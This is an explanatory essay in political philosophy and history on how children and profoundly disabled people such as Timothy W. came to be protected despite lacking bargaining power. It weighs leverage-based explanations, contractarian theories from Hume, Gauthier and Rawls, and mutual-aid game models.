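# How children and disabled people gained moral protection without bargaining power

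## Leverage, moral inclusion and the groups that lack bargaining power

Over the past two centuries, many countries have extended legal protection to groups that earlier generations neglected or exploited, including workers, women, children and disabled people. Historians, economists and philosophers disagree about why. One influential type of explanation is that a group wins protection once it has power over others, either because it can hurt them through strikes, riots or revolt, or because it has something they want. This fits workers well but fits children and many disabled people badly, since they could threaten nobody and had little to trade, yet still gained schooling, public support and enforceable rights.

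Timothy W., as the courts called him, was a boy from Rochester, New Hampshire, born two months early in December 1975. He then had a brain hemorrhage and meningitis. He was quadriplegic and cortically blind, had seizures, and had a profound intellectual disability. In March 1980 the local school district decided that he was not "capable of benefitting" from education and so had no claim to any, which began a nine-year dispute. A federal district judge sided with the school district, ruling that the Education for All Handicapped Children Act of 1975 covered only children who could benefit. "Surely, Congress would not legislate futility," he wrote, as Education Week (1988) reported. An appeals court reversed him, holding in *Timothy W. v. Rochester, New Hampshire, School District* (Bownes, 1989) that the Act covered every disabled child, however severe the disability, and that nobody had to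 prove a benefit first. Congress had even given priority to children who received no schooling at all and then, within each kind of disability, to the most severely disabled of those whose schooling was inadequate.

Timothy received services until he was 22, and news accounts put the cost at about $15,000 a year (Samuels, 2014, *Landmark Special Ed. Case Confirming 'Zero Reject' Rule Marks 25 Years*). For years, one of his educational goals was to follow a light consistently with his eyes. He died a few years after leaving school. He had no labor to withhold and realistically never would. A bargain would have reversed the ranking of the children, putting the most likely future workers first.

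But he had powerful allies. His mother had a lawyer from a disability rights center. The Justice Department, four senators and several disability associations filed briefs supporting him, while the National School Boards Association filed one against him. Whether allies like these make his case consistent with the power-based explanation depends on the exact version of that explanation.

Leverage here means the power to make others better or worse off, and so to give them a selfish reason to treat you well. The philosopher Allen Buchanan (2012) uses a near equivalent, "strategic properties", in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* for a person's capacity to contribute to the welfare of others or to threaten it. A striking miner has leverage, and so does a voter in a close election. Timothy's mother would have suffered if he had suffered, but that gave him no leverage over her, because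 it depended entirely on her already caring about him.

Moral inclusion means that others count someone's interests for their own sake. It comes in degrees. The weakest is sympathy, which may move a passer-by to give a coin but obliges nobody. With legal protection, the state forbids certain harms or pays for certain help, though officials may still decide whether to act. An enforceable right allows the protected person, or someone on that person's behalf, to go to court and win. The fullest degree is a say in decisions, through a vote or a seat where people make the rules. Someone can have one of these without the next, as Timothy had a right that a court would enforce but never had a say. A protective law also doesn't prove that its makers cared about whoever it protects, since a law against maiming a neighbor's ox exists for the neighbor's benefit.

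### The case for leverage

According to the leverage account, moral and legal protection spreads to a group only when, and because, the group gains leverage. One can accept this causal claim and reject the moral doctrine that people without leverage have no standing, or the reverse. Buchanan finds that doctrine in Hobbes, in a passage of Hume and most fully in David Gauthier.

The best evidence for the leverage account comes from the spread of the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give votes to poorer people who would then tax them. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

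That leaves the question of why frightened elites did not simply pay the poor off. Acemoglu and Robinson answer it with a model of a rich minority and a poor majority. In some years the poor could carry out a revolution and in others they could not; let *q* be the chance that any given year is a dangerous one. In a dangerous year the rich can hand over money, or they can extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets the taxes for good. Money stops flowing once the danger passes, and the poor know it. Write *D* for what democracy is worth to a poor person over time, *R* for what a revolution is worth, *T* for the largest net transfer the rich can make in a year, and β (below 1) for the weight people put on next year relative to this one. The most the rich can offer while keeping power is then worth

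$$D - \frac{\beta(1-q)T}{1-\beta}$$

where the second term stands for the transfers that a poor person expects to miss in quiet years. If the whole expression falls below *R* while *D* stays above it, only the vote will prevent a revolution. Suppose β is 0.9 and the transfer is 10 a year, so that receiving it forever is worth 100. If dangerous years are rare, with *q* at 0.1, the elite's promise is worth only 19. With *q* at 0.9 it is worth 91.

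So elites give the vote to a group whose leverage comes in rare bursts, but they can keep a group with steady leverage content with money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, built a welfare state before it had a working democracy. The model also implies that a right can outlive the threat that produced it, so the laws in force at a given moment are an unreliable guide to who has leverage then. The model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) drops that assumption. In that version, the rich may mount a coup, and very unequal societies are the least likely to stay democratic.

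The timing of reform supports their case. Enlightenment ideas about equality had circulated widely in Europe by the early 1800s, but Sweden and Germany became full democracies only in 1918 and 1919, amid economic crisis and unrest. In Britain, Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to widen the franchise and failed. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, and Parliament passed a reform act the next year.

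Statistical work on the British case is more mixed. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots of 1830–31 within ten kilometers of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831. Aidt, Leon and colleagues review this and related research on Europe and Africa in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, and conclude that credible threats of revolution have systematically triggered reform. Aidt and Franck (2019) reached a somewhat different result in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, which examined how members of the House of Commons voted on the reform bill in March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role, while violence had some influence in towns and none in the countryside.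 Some members backed reform because their counties stood to gain seats. Mass support is hard to classify as either persuasion or pressure, since a large peaceful crowd can both persuade a politician and worry him.

Acemoglu and Robinson themselves make an exception for women. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations but never came close to threatening a revolution, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute votes for women mostly to changed attitudes. They add that these votes moved little money from rich to poor, so values could decide the matter. The exception is sensible, and it suggests that moral concern can win people rights when granting them costs little. Timothy's case is hard to classify this way. His schooling was expensive for one pupil, but so few children are as disabled as he was that a rich country can easily afford to school them all.

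The philosopher Philip Kitcher applies the idea to both the origin of morality and the world's poor today. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), as Buchanan reconstructs it, early human bands needed every adult's cooperation, so each adult in effect had a veto and the rules had to heed everyone's wishes. That equality is long gone, but Kitcher argues that gross inequality cannot last, given the means of "violent retaliation now increasingly available to the poor and oppressed". Buchanan and Powell quote and dispute this remark in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. Buchanan's own reply is that the rich have become very good at shielding themselves from the harmful effects of inequality. Kitcher's account is also hard to extend to dependents, because only adults had a veto even in the founding bands.

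### Strong and weak versions, and five ways out

The strong leverage account holds that no group gets protection without leverage. The weak account holds only that leverage usually helps groups win protection sooner, win more of it, or keep it more securely. A single well-documented group could refute the strong account if it had no leverage and still won lasting, enforced protection that required sacrifices from others. Refuting the weak account would require comparing many groups and finding that gaining or losing leverage made no difference to how others treated them. The franchise studies are decent support for the weak account. They cannot establish the strong one, because they mostly concern people who had leverage and won, and the exception for women counts against it.

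Timothy's case also seems to count against the strong version. Its defenders can account for him and people like him in five ways, all of which describe things that do happen.

The most important route to protection is the proxy, a person or group with leverage that acts for someone without it. British schooling is a national example. Children could not vote, but many of their fathers could after the 1867 reform, which gave working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Parliament then passed the Education Act of 1870 and made schooling free in 1891, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson plausibly attribute these changes to the wider franchise, though their French figures show primary enrollment rising from 51 to 68 percent under the Second Empire, before democracy returned.

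Children also have future power, the leverage they will hold as adults. A ten-year-old will one day earn, pay taxes, vote and perhaps decide how well to look after the old. The insurance motive is concern about one's own future: a healthy worker may support help for blind people, much as he would buy insurance, because he could lose his sight next year.

A protective law can also benefit people other than those it protects. If a law takes children out of the mills, adults who compete for the same jobs may earn more, and special education provides jobs for therapists. Reputation is another motive, since people who are kind to the powerless can gain trust, business or votes from onlookers.

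Each of these hypotheses is reasonable, but a theorist who can choose freely among them can explain anything. Almost everyone has a relative or well-wisher, suffers from something that others fear, or supports somebody's job, and someone is nearly always watching. An explanation also fails to account for the change if it fits the exclusion of disabled children as well as it fits the Act that ended it. In 1970, disabled children already had mothers, accidents already happened, and therapists already wanted work. Yet Congress found in 1975, as Bownes recounts, that a million disabled children were entirely outside the public schools.

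The notion of an interest can stretch in the same way. The legal scholar Derrick Bell argued that Black Americans win advances when those advances also serve white interests. His thesis closely resembles the leverage account and makes some uncomfortable predictions. Johnson, in *Trying to Save the White Man's Soul*, adds a "spiritual interest" and a "democratic interest" that always converge. That may be shrewd advice for advocates, but as an explanation it is much harder to prove wrong than Bell's thesis, because a person who treats others justly for the sake of his own soul is very hard to tell apart from a person with a conscience.

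To make predictions, a leverage theorist therefore has to say in advance which route protects a group and what should happen where that route is unavailable. If children are protected because proxies such as parents bargain for them, orphans should fare worse than other children. If voters support disabled people as insurance for themselves, they should be more generous about blindness, which can begin at forty, than about a condition that only begins at birth. If children are helped because they will later hold power, those who are not expected to grow up should get less help. If protection depends on third parties gaining from it, it should end when they no longer gain, and if it depends on concern for reputation, it should weaken when nobody is watching.

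### Four groups and the routes open to them

"Children and disabled people" is too coarse a category for this purpose, because the routes open to its members differ a great deal.

| | Children with parents | Orphans | Physically disabled adults who vote and protest | People with profound lifelong intellectual disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own leverage now | Little | Little | Votes, protest, work | Practically none |
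| Proxy | Parents | Charities, officials, some relatives | Available, less needed | Parents while they live; guardians and lawyers |
| Future power | Yes | Yes | Already in hand | No |
| Insurance motive | Slight: no adult becomes a child again | Parents who fear dying young | Strong: anyone may be injured | Slight: the condition cannot begin in adulthood |
| Third-party gain | Competing adult workers, later employers | The same, but users of cheap orphan labor lose | Families, employers | Families, paid carers |
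| Reputation motive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Physically disabled adults barely test the strong account. They can vote, sue in their own names, block roads and, if the workplace is accessible, go to work, so a leverage theorist has little trouble explaining the rights they win. Orphans are more informative, because losing their parents removes their best proxies without changing their future power. A gap in protection between orphans and other children would be only a rough measure of how much proxies matter, because orphans also tend to be poorer.

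The protection of people with profound lifelong intellectual disability is the hardest to explain by self-interest. They will never have future power. Nor can a healthy forty-year-old support their protection as ordinary insurance for himself, because he cannot turn out to have been disabled from birth. He may fear dementia or a brain injury that would leave him just as dependent, and a couple expecting a baby may fear for the baby, though the couple's fear presupposes that they care about the child. Third parties gain something, but the money that paid a therapist to work with Timothy could have paid her to work with a child more likely to earn a living. People may also help for the sake of their reputation, but that doesn't explain why onlookers admire this sort of kindness.

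The remaining explanation is that a proxy uses leverage on the powerless person's behalf. Timothy's lawyer told Samuels that the mother "didn't settle for just anything", and also that parents find it very difficult to enforce such rights in court, so these rights may be only about as effective as the person pressing them. Leverage plainly mattered, but it was his mother's, and she used it because she cared about him. He had done nothing to secure that care. The proxy explanation shows how concern for a powerless person becomes law, but it doesn't explain the concern. A theorist who relies on it has moved from "the group needs leverage" to "someone who cares about the group needs leverage", which is a much weaker claim.

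Leverage may still explain part of this. Congress counted eight million disabled children in 1975, most of them far less disabled than Timothy, and their parents were a large group of voters. Children like him could have gained protection as part of that larger coalition. It is harder to see why a coalition built on votes would have given the most severely disabled children high priority.

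## What bargaining theories of justice say about people who cannot bargain

The leverage account is a causal claim that groups gain protection because they gain power. Some philosophers make a parallel claim about what people owe one another. In their theory, called justice as mutual advantage, justice consists of the rules that self-interested people would accept because each of them gains from having them. The gains come from the cooperative surplus, which is whatever people produce by cooperating beyond what they would have had otherwise. The vulnerability objection is that people who can add nothing to the surplus give the others no selfish reason to include them, so the theory seems to imply that they are owed no justice. Peter Vanderschraaf, who defends a version of mutual advantage, accepts that a theory with this result would be "no proper account of justice at all", as the economist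 Sugden reports in a 2021 reply to him. Vanderschraaf's list of vulnerable people includes infants, young children, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth.

The causal claim that bargaining power explains protection and the moral claim that it justifies protection are independent and need separate arguments. Even if every member of Congress who voted for the Education for All Handicapped Children Act had done so purely to win parents' votes, the country might still have owed Timothy W. his schooling. And if they had all acted from compassion, a believer in mutual advantage could still call the schooling a gift that taxpayers could have withheld without wronging him.

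### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume gave the problem its best-known form in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among humans, rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and only our kindness would protect them from us.

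The conclusion follows from Hume's narrow idea of justice as the rules that secure possessions, let people transfer them by consent and make promises binding. These rules are useful among people who are moderately selfish, have moderately scarce goods and cannot overpower one another. If the strong can take what they want without consequences, the rules are of no use to them.

It is not obvious which creatures Hume meant. His example was animals, but Zagorac (2015) notes in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that he also mentioned American Indians and women. Hume wrote that Europeans had been "tempted to imagine" themselves as far above the Indians as people are above animals, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Women, however, were "commonly able to break" the confederacy of men against them, an explanation that relies on women's leverage.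 The philosopher Brian Barry added that humans would fit the description if they met a species with sufficiently advanced technology.

According to Sugden, the creatures lose less than it seems by getting humanity instead of justice. In the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume held that an act is a moral obligation because people feel blame toward anyone who fails to do it. People blame a father who neglects his children, and Sugden thinks it safe to assume that Hume considered this duty just as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The two duties differ in where the blame comes from. Parents naturally love their children, and bystanders naturally sympathize. But nobody has a natural urge to repay a rich creditor, so Hume needed a longer explanation for debts, in which people first adopt the rules out of self-interest and only later, through sympathy with those harmed by cheating, come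 to see breaking them as wrong. Duties of humanity could also have the force of law. In Hume's Britain, every parish had to use local property taxes to relieve its destitute inhabitants and care for pauper children.

If this reading is right, Hume thought that property rules depended on bargaining power but that the protection of children did not. He was also trying to explain moral feelings, as a kind of experimental psychologist, and Sugden doubts that a follower of Hume should care whether help for the vulnerable "really" counts as justice. This account of the *Treatise* is persuasive, but it is less reassuring about the creatures, who appear only in the later book, where Hume gives them no claim they could enforce.

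Zagorac thinks that the sentiment of humanity protects the vulnerable too weakly. She says it "feels extensive, but acts narrow" because people can pity anyone, including characters in plays, but mostly act for those close to them. If she is right, powerless people should do well among those who know them and badly among strangers.

### Gauthier's bargain

Hume's explanation does not show why someone who lacks humane feelings should be moral. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier set out to show that moral rules bind even people who care only about themselves. Moore explains in a critical essay on Gauthier that self-interest is an attractive starting point because nobody finds it a mysterious motive. If moral rules serve our interests, it is easy to see why we would obey them.

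Gauthier begins with rational individuals who each try to get as much as possible of whatever they want. When they all do this directly, the result is often worse for everyone than another they could have reached. Two neighbors who steal each other's crops would both do better if neither stole. They therefore have reason to agree on limits to what each may do. Gauthier's bargainers know their own talents and press for as large a share of the gains from cooperation as they can get, but he forbids them to bargain with anything they gained by making the others worse off.

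An agreement is of little use if people break it whenever that pays. Gauthier's answer is that it is rational to become the sort of person who keeps fair terms with others of the same sort, because people can partly tell who is trustworthy and will refuse to deal with cheats. Some simple numbers show how this works. Say that two people who cooperate get 2 each and two who don't get 1 each, while a cheat who fools a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0. People meet at random. Let *r* be the share of them who are disposed to cooperate, *p* the chance that two cooperators recognize each other, and *q* the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator. Compared with never cooperating, a cooperator can expect to gain *rp* from other cooperators and to lose (1 − *r*)*q* to cheats. A cheat can expect to gain 2*rq*. Being a cooperator is the better policy if

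$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+r}{r}$$

If half the population cooperates, two cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as a cheat is to fool one of them.

If one of the cooperators had nothing to contribute, his partner would get at most 1 from dealing fairly with him, which she would have had anyway. She would therefore gain nothing by doing so, however well people judge character. Gauthier's ban on exploiting others before the bargain wouldn't protect him either, because the ban is meant to make cooperation possible, and nobody would gain from cooperating with him.

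Gauthier accepted this result. He admitted that his theory did not match all the "plain duties" of conventional morality, and wrote that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In a passage that Stark quotes in *Contractarianism and cooperation* (2009), he observed that modern medicine allows ever larger transfers to people who lower the average level of well-being. He exempted the old because they had paid for their care by working earlier. He said that the main problem was care for disabled people, and that talk of helping them to lead "productive lives" hid how the help might cost more than they could ever produce. Timothy's schooling is the sort of spending he had in mind.

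This doesn't mean that Gauthier wanted anyone to neglect disabled children. People who care about them have every reason to help. His theory implies only that a person who neither cares nor helps has made no mistake that an appeal to his own interests could reveal, though that is still a large concession for a theory of morality.

Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, avoided this problem by denying that anyone was too powerless to bargain. He argued that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by cunning or with allies. Stark calls this implausible, and rightly, because an infant cannot plot.

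### Why Rawls set severe disability aside

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also described justice as the object of an agreement, but he thought that bargaining power should have no influence on it. Stark illustrates the disagreement with two people, Marty and Mary, who will receive $100 if they can agree on how to divide it. Marty is desperate and Mary hardly cares whether she gets anything, so when Mary insists on $75, Marty accepts $25 because it is better than nothing. Both gain and consent, but Rawls would deny that the split is just, since it merely reflects Mary's stronger position. He wrote that giving to each "according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

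Rawls's remedy was to imagine people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or values. Someone who might turn out to be either Mary or Marty would want terms she could accept as either. Rawls thought people in this position would allow only those inequalities of wealth that benefit the worst off.

The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance make no provision for severe disability, because he stipulated that every member of the society is "fully cooperating" over a complete life. They know that they are not choosing for anyone with a severe and permanent disability, so they have no self-interested reason to provide for such people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), they even have some reason not to, since the cost would fall on the people they are choosing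 for. Rawls defended the stipulation as a way to solve the simplest case before extending the theory to harder ones, and he put severe disability aside only "for the time being".

Gauthier could not remove the exclusion without giving up his central argument, whereas Rawls, as Stark shows, added it as a separate stipulation. Without it, people behind the veil would choose for contributors and non-contributors alike. Stark also thinks that postponing the question is riskier than Rawls supposed, because what people would agree to depends on what they are like. Terms that suit people who can work may be unacceptable to people who can't, and they will have to live under the same institutions. Henry Richardson has proposed dropping the stipulation. Martha Nussbaum replies that a theory without reciprocity or rough equality of powers is hardly a contract theory, which may be true but seems a minor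 drawback.

### Buchanan's two kinds of justice

Allen Buchanan's *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) distinguishes two kinds of theory. In theories of justice as reciprocity, only people who can contribute to the cooperative surplus have claims of justice. Subject-centered theories base these claims on what people are, regardless of what they can contribute or threaten. Gauthier's theory is clearly of the first kind. Buchanan put Rawls's there too, but Rawls's defenders object. Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010) reports Samuel Freeman's reply that Rawls considered the capacity for a sense of justice sufficient, but not necessary, for having claims of justice.

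Subject-centered theories of justice must still specify which features of a person matter, and that choice determines whether they cover someone like Timothy. A capacity for a sense of justice would cover physically disabled adults and, if potential counts, most children, but probably not him. A capacity to suffer would cover him, and also many animals. Subject-centered theorists must also give up the main advantage of Gauthier's theory, an argument that could move somebody who is indifferent to other people. But that argument moves such a person only where they benefit from cooperation, so giving it up is a smaller loss than it first appears.

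Another difficulty for reciprocity is that people's ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organizes work. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) cites data showing that Americans with cognitive impairments earned about four times as much in ordinary workplaces as similarly disabled people did in sheltered workshops, which employed disabled people separately and often for very low pay. Wages are an imperfect measure of contribution, and ordinary employers may have picked the more capable workers. Still, people's failure to contribute can hardly justify a rule that keeps them from contributing. This argument would bring many disabled people into Gauthier's bargain, but not Timothy, because no redesign of the workplace would have given him a job.

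### Attempts to bring dependents back in

Several philosophers have tried to show that an agreement among contributors can cover dependents. In *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, Becker (2005) addressed a "tough crowd" of selfish people who drive hard bargains. He started from self-interest because people disagree so deeply about what makes a life good that they have little other common ground. He argued that even the tough crowd would accept a generous form of reciprocity, because they know that they and the people they love are likely to need care at some point. They would treat health as a basic good for society to secure, in effect buying social insurance.

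This is a good argument for helping people with conditions that anyone might develop. Becker wanted health to include the psychological capacities a person needs to act rationally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the tough crowd might care only about survival and physical comfort. They would then pay for Timothy's medicine but not for teaching him to follow a light with his eyes. Congenital disability is a bigger problem, since the insurance motive doesn't cover conditions that people can only be born with. Nussbaum, as Silvers and Francis quote her, doubts that anyone can reliably pull justice out of "the hat of rational self-interest".

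Becker's bargainers also want protection for people they love, which suggests a different way to repair the theory. Timothy's mother could bargain, and she would have rejected any terms that abandoned her son, so he would have secondary standing through her. This is plausible as an explanation of how he came to have a right, and it is the proxy route again. It is much weaker as a justification, because a child whom no bargainer loves would have no standing at all. The duty would also be owed to the mother, so she could release everyone else from it if she stopped caring.

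Love also weakens a person's bargaining position. A mother who needs special schooling for her son is in Marty's position, and a neighbor without children can hold out for better terms, as Mary did. In a passage that Stark quotes, Gauthier credits feminist thinkers with showing how feelings for others can lead people to accept arrangements that exploit them. His remedy was to require that the terms benefit each person even when her feelings for others are not counted. But if the mother has to set aside her feelings for Timothy, no one in the bargain has a reason to bring up his needs.

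Silvers and Francis think it is a mistake to model agreement on bargaining at all. People can also reach agreement by developing trust, and someone who cannot bargain can still trust. They borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's definition of trust as accepting another person's power over something you care about, confident that she won't use it to do harm. Baier notes that the handshake began as a way for each person to put his weapon hand in the other's control. A dependent person may never repay a trustworthy carer directly, but relationships like theirs build a general climate of trust that benefits everybody. Disabled people would thus help to make the social agreement, rather than wait for others to extend its benefits to them, as they do in other theories.

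Silvers and Francis raise the worry that trusting people are easy to exploit. They reply that bargaining theorists have no better solution, since they avoid the problem only by assuming that all the parties are equally strong. An agreement founded on trust must also survive repeated dealings, and people who have been betrayed once or twice will stop trusting. This restrains anyone who needs the other party's trust. However, Timothy could not choose other carers, and if he had stopped trusting the ones he had, hardly anyone else would have lost by it. It is also unclear how much his trust added to the general climate of trust. Able-bodied people might trust one another while neglecting him, and if his protection depended on what his trust was worth to them, he would still have to earn that protection.

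Stark proposes confining reciprocity to people who are not dependent. She thinks most of us hold two ideas about justice, that cooperating people should not take advantage of one another and that every person deserves equal concern and respect. Reciprocity suits relations among contributors, where the main danger is exploitation. Because the danger for dependents is neglect, relations with them call for separate principles that meet their needs and protect their self-respect. Rawls's theory would then be only part of a theory of justice, and the rest would still need to be developed.

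The philosopher Eva Kittay argues that a theory of justice must address dependency from the start. Everyone needs care for years, and Rawls's scheme leaves out those who give it as well as those who receive it. The separate principles would also draw on the same public money, and Stark concedes that working them out may force drastic changes in the principles for contributors. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, objects to separate treatment more generally, because it gives people who can't fully take part in the agreement an unequal status. He would rather include as equals everyone with whom others share goals, among them children and many disabled people. Timothy might be hard to place even in Stark's scheme, because she grounds the claims of dependents in personhood, and a person in Rawls's sense must be capable of having a sense of justice and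 an idea of a good life.

Lister's proposal is simpler and closer to how people ordinarily think. He separates people who can't reciprocate from people who won't. Someone who refuses to do a share she could do fails to treat the others as equals, but being unable to do it shows them no disrespect. Contributors can therefore demand reciprocity from everyone who is able to give it without demanding it from a severely disabled child. This seems right, but it gives up the idea that leverage justifies protection. The contributors owe the child something because he is their equal, a status he didn't get by bargaining.

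### What history can settle

Historical evidence can help show whether bargaining power explains why people are protected, but it cannot show by itself whether bargaining power justifies that protection. Timothy might have had a claim to protection even if every society had neglected children like him, and Gauthier could respond to evidence of universal care by saying that people are often kinder than reason requires.

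Nussbaum suggests that the early social contract theorists overlooked disabled people because seventeenth- and eighteenth-century society did not include them. Silvers and Francis disagree, pointing to Samuel Johnson. He was blind in one eye, deaf in one ear and at times too depressed to get out of bed, but his contemporaries saw a brilliant man with some oddities. Johnson is a poor test case, since a celebrated writer has plenty to offer. Settling this dispute would help explain why the theorists wrote as they did. It would not show whether their theories were correct, though the two questions are easily confused.

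History can still test bargaining theorists' factual assumptions, including those about who can contribute. Silvers and Francis note that falsehoods about biological inferiority long supported the view that women and racial minorities could not bargain or reciprocate. Hume observed that Europeans made a similar mistake about American Indians. Claims that a group has nothing to offer therefore deserve suspicion, especially when the people making them benefit from excluding that group.

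Assumptions about motives can also be tested. Lister explains that Rawls believed even people with a sense of justice will do their part only if they expect others to do theirs. Taxpayers who support people with profound disabilities for decades evidently don't insist on a contribution from every recipient. They may be generous, or they may insist on contributions only from those who are able to make them. They may also benefit in ways that are hard to see, and Vanderschraaf has built a game-theoretic model in which purely self-interested people keep up this kind of support.

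## Game models in which self-interested agents support people who cannot contribute

Vanderschraaf built his model on an older game by Sugden, who took the idea from a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick or injured to work, his colleagues took up a voluntary collection for him.

### The Mutual Aid Game

In Sugden's Mutual Aid Game, a group of workers meets over many periods. In each period, a random worker falls sick, and each of the others decides whether to give him money. A gift is worth much more to the sick worker than it costs the giver, so they would all be better off if everyone gave. But a selfish worker would rather keep his money and still collect when he falls sick.

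The custom can survive among selfish people if they keep track of who has done his share. Everyone starts in good standing. When a worker in good standing falls sick, all the others must contribute, and anyone who doesn't loses his good standing. He gets it back by making the next contribution the rule requires of him, but if he falls sick before then, his colleagues give him nothing. Punishing him costs them nothing, since they do it by keeping their money.

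Someone who could never contribute would lose his standing the first time a colleague fell sick, and would never regain it. To represent Vanderschraaf's idea in this simpler setting, Sugden includes some members who fall sick as often as the rest but can never contribute, and changes the rule only so that they always count as in good standing. A worker who refuses to help one of them loses his standing, just as he would for refusing an able colleague.

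An invented example shows what this costs the able workers. Suppose there are ten workers, two of whom can never contribute, and a contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. An able worker falls sick in one period out of ten, on average, and then gets 3 from each of the other seven able workers, or 21 in all. In the other nine periods he pays 1. Per period, he can therefore expect

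$$0.1 \times 21 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$$

An able worker would get 0 with no scheme, so he gains by belonging even though two members never pay in. He would gain more if the able workers excluded those two dependents. He would still receive 21 when sick but would pay in only seven periods out of ten, for a net gain of 2.1 − 0.7 = 1.4. In total, the eight able workers would gain 1.6 from the exclusion and the two dependents would lose 4.8.

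It isn't enough that the scheme as a whole is worth having, since each worker would do best to refuse and still collect. The risk of falling sick while in bad standing is what deters him. Let δ be the chance that the game continues after any given period, and let *L* be what a worker can expect to lose by starting a period in bad standing. There is a 0.1 chance that he falls sick in that period, misses the 21 and is still in bad standing afterwards. Otherwise he pays what the rule requires and regains his standing. So

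$$L = 0.1\,(21 + \delta L), \qquad \text{or} \qquad L = \frac{2.1}{1 - 0.1\delta}$$

A worker who refuses to pay keeps 1 now but loses δ*L* in expectation. Paying is worth it if δ*L* is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.45. This is not demanding, because at 0.45 workers can expect less than one further period on average. With δ at 0.9, a worker who refuses keeps 1 and loses about 2.1 in expectation. But a worker who is about to retire might well stop paying.

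The two dependents have no leverage in this game, but the able workers have leverage over one another, and the rule makes them use it on the dependents' behalf. Each worker is therefore a proxy for the dependents, whether or not he cares about them. If the strong leverage account means that selfish people could never protect a group that has no leverage of its own, the game is a counterexample.

Excluding the dependents is just as stable, however. In a group that helps only its able members, a single worker who gave to a dependent would lose 1 and get nothing back. The game therefore fits American public schools equally well before and after 1975, so it can't explain why the law changed.

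To do better than 1.2, the able workers have to change the custom together. Some of them could leave and form a group that helps only its own members. The number who must leave for them to benefit depends on the number of dependents.

| Members (of ten) who can never contribute | Able worker's gain per period if everyone is helped | Gain if the able exclude the dependents | Able workers who must leave together to gain |
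|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6 of 7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 5 of 6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 of 4 |

With two dependents, the inclusive scheme is fairly secure. If only seven of the able workers left, they would get 1.2 each, the same as they get by staying. As the number of dependents rises, smaller factions can profit by leaving, and once six of the ten cannot contribute, the able workers are no better off with the scheme than without it.

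The example probably makes leaving look harder than it is. In the game, a sick worker gets more help when there are more givers, so a small group gives its sick members less. A real insurance fund needs only enough members to cover its claims, and a fund for healthy people can be far smaller than a country.

Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, found a similar weakness in a model where people belong to a small local group and to a larger group that includes all the local ones. They can contribute to a common fund at either level, then play a mutual aid game with a standing rule, in which contributors help one another and refuse the rest. When a whole local group switches to contributing only to its own fund, the wider cooperation survives only if its benefit is greater than the benefits of all the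 local funds combined. With five local groups, it must be more than five times the benefit of one local fund. Nobody in the model is permanently dependent, so it bears only indirectly on people who cannot contribute, but it gives some reason to expect wide schemes to break up into narrower ones even when the wide scheme brings greater benefits.

### Vanderschraaf's providers and recipients

Vanderschraaf's own model, the Provider-Recipient Game, allows people to be dependent for different amounts of time. The philosopher Lina Eriksson describes it in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (2022) and argues that it fails to solve the problem. In each period, some people are active and others are inactive, and they are paired with new partners. An active person may be a provider, who produces something valuable and decides how much of it to offer their partner. An active recipient can reject the offer,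 which destroys the good and leaves both with nothing. An inactive person is a passive recipient, who can only take whatever the provider gives. Experimenters call the first case an ultimatum game and the second a dictator game.

A selfish provider who met a passive recipient only once would keep everything. In the repeated game, he shares because later partners will treat him according to his record. A person is innocent if he has always offered half to innocent partners, and guilty if he has ever offered one less. Providers are supposed to offer half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients are supposed to accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one. A guilty person therefore gets nothing as a recipient, and as a provider he loses what he has produced whenever the recipient is active.

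These penalties are harsher than those in Sugden's game, because guilt is permanent. Imposing them also requires a greater sacrifice, because an active recipient who rejects a guilty provider's offer gives up her own share. As in Sugden's game, the penalties protect people who can't act, though only those who can act impose them. Someone who never provides can never offer too little, so he stays innocent for life.

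A rabbit would also count as innocent under this test. The game starts with a fixed set of members and doesn't explain how they became members, although membership was the whole dispute for someone like Timothy W.

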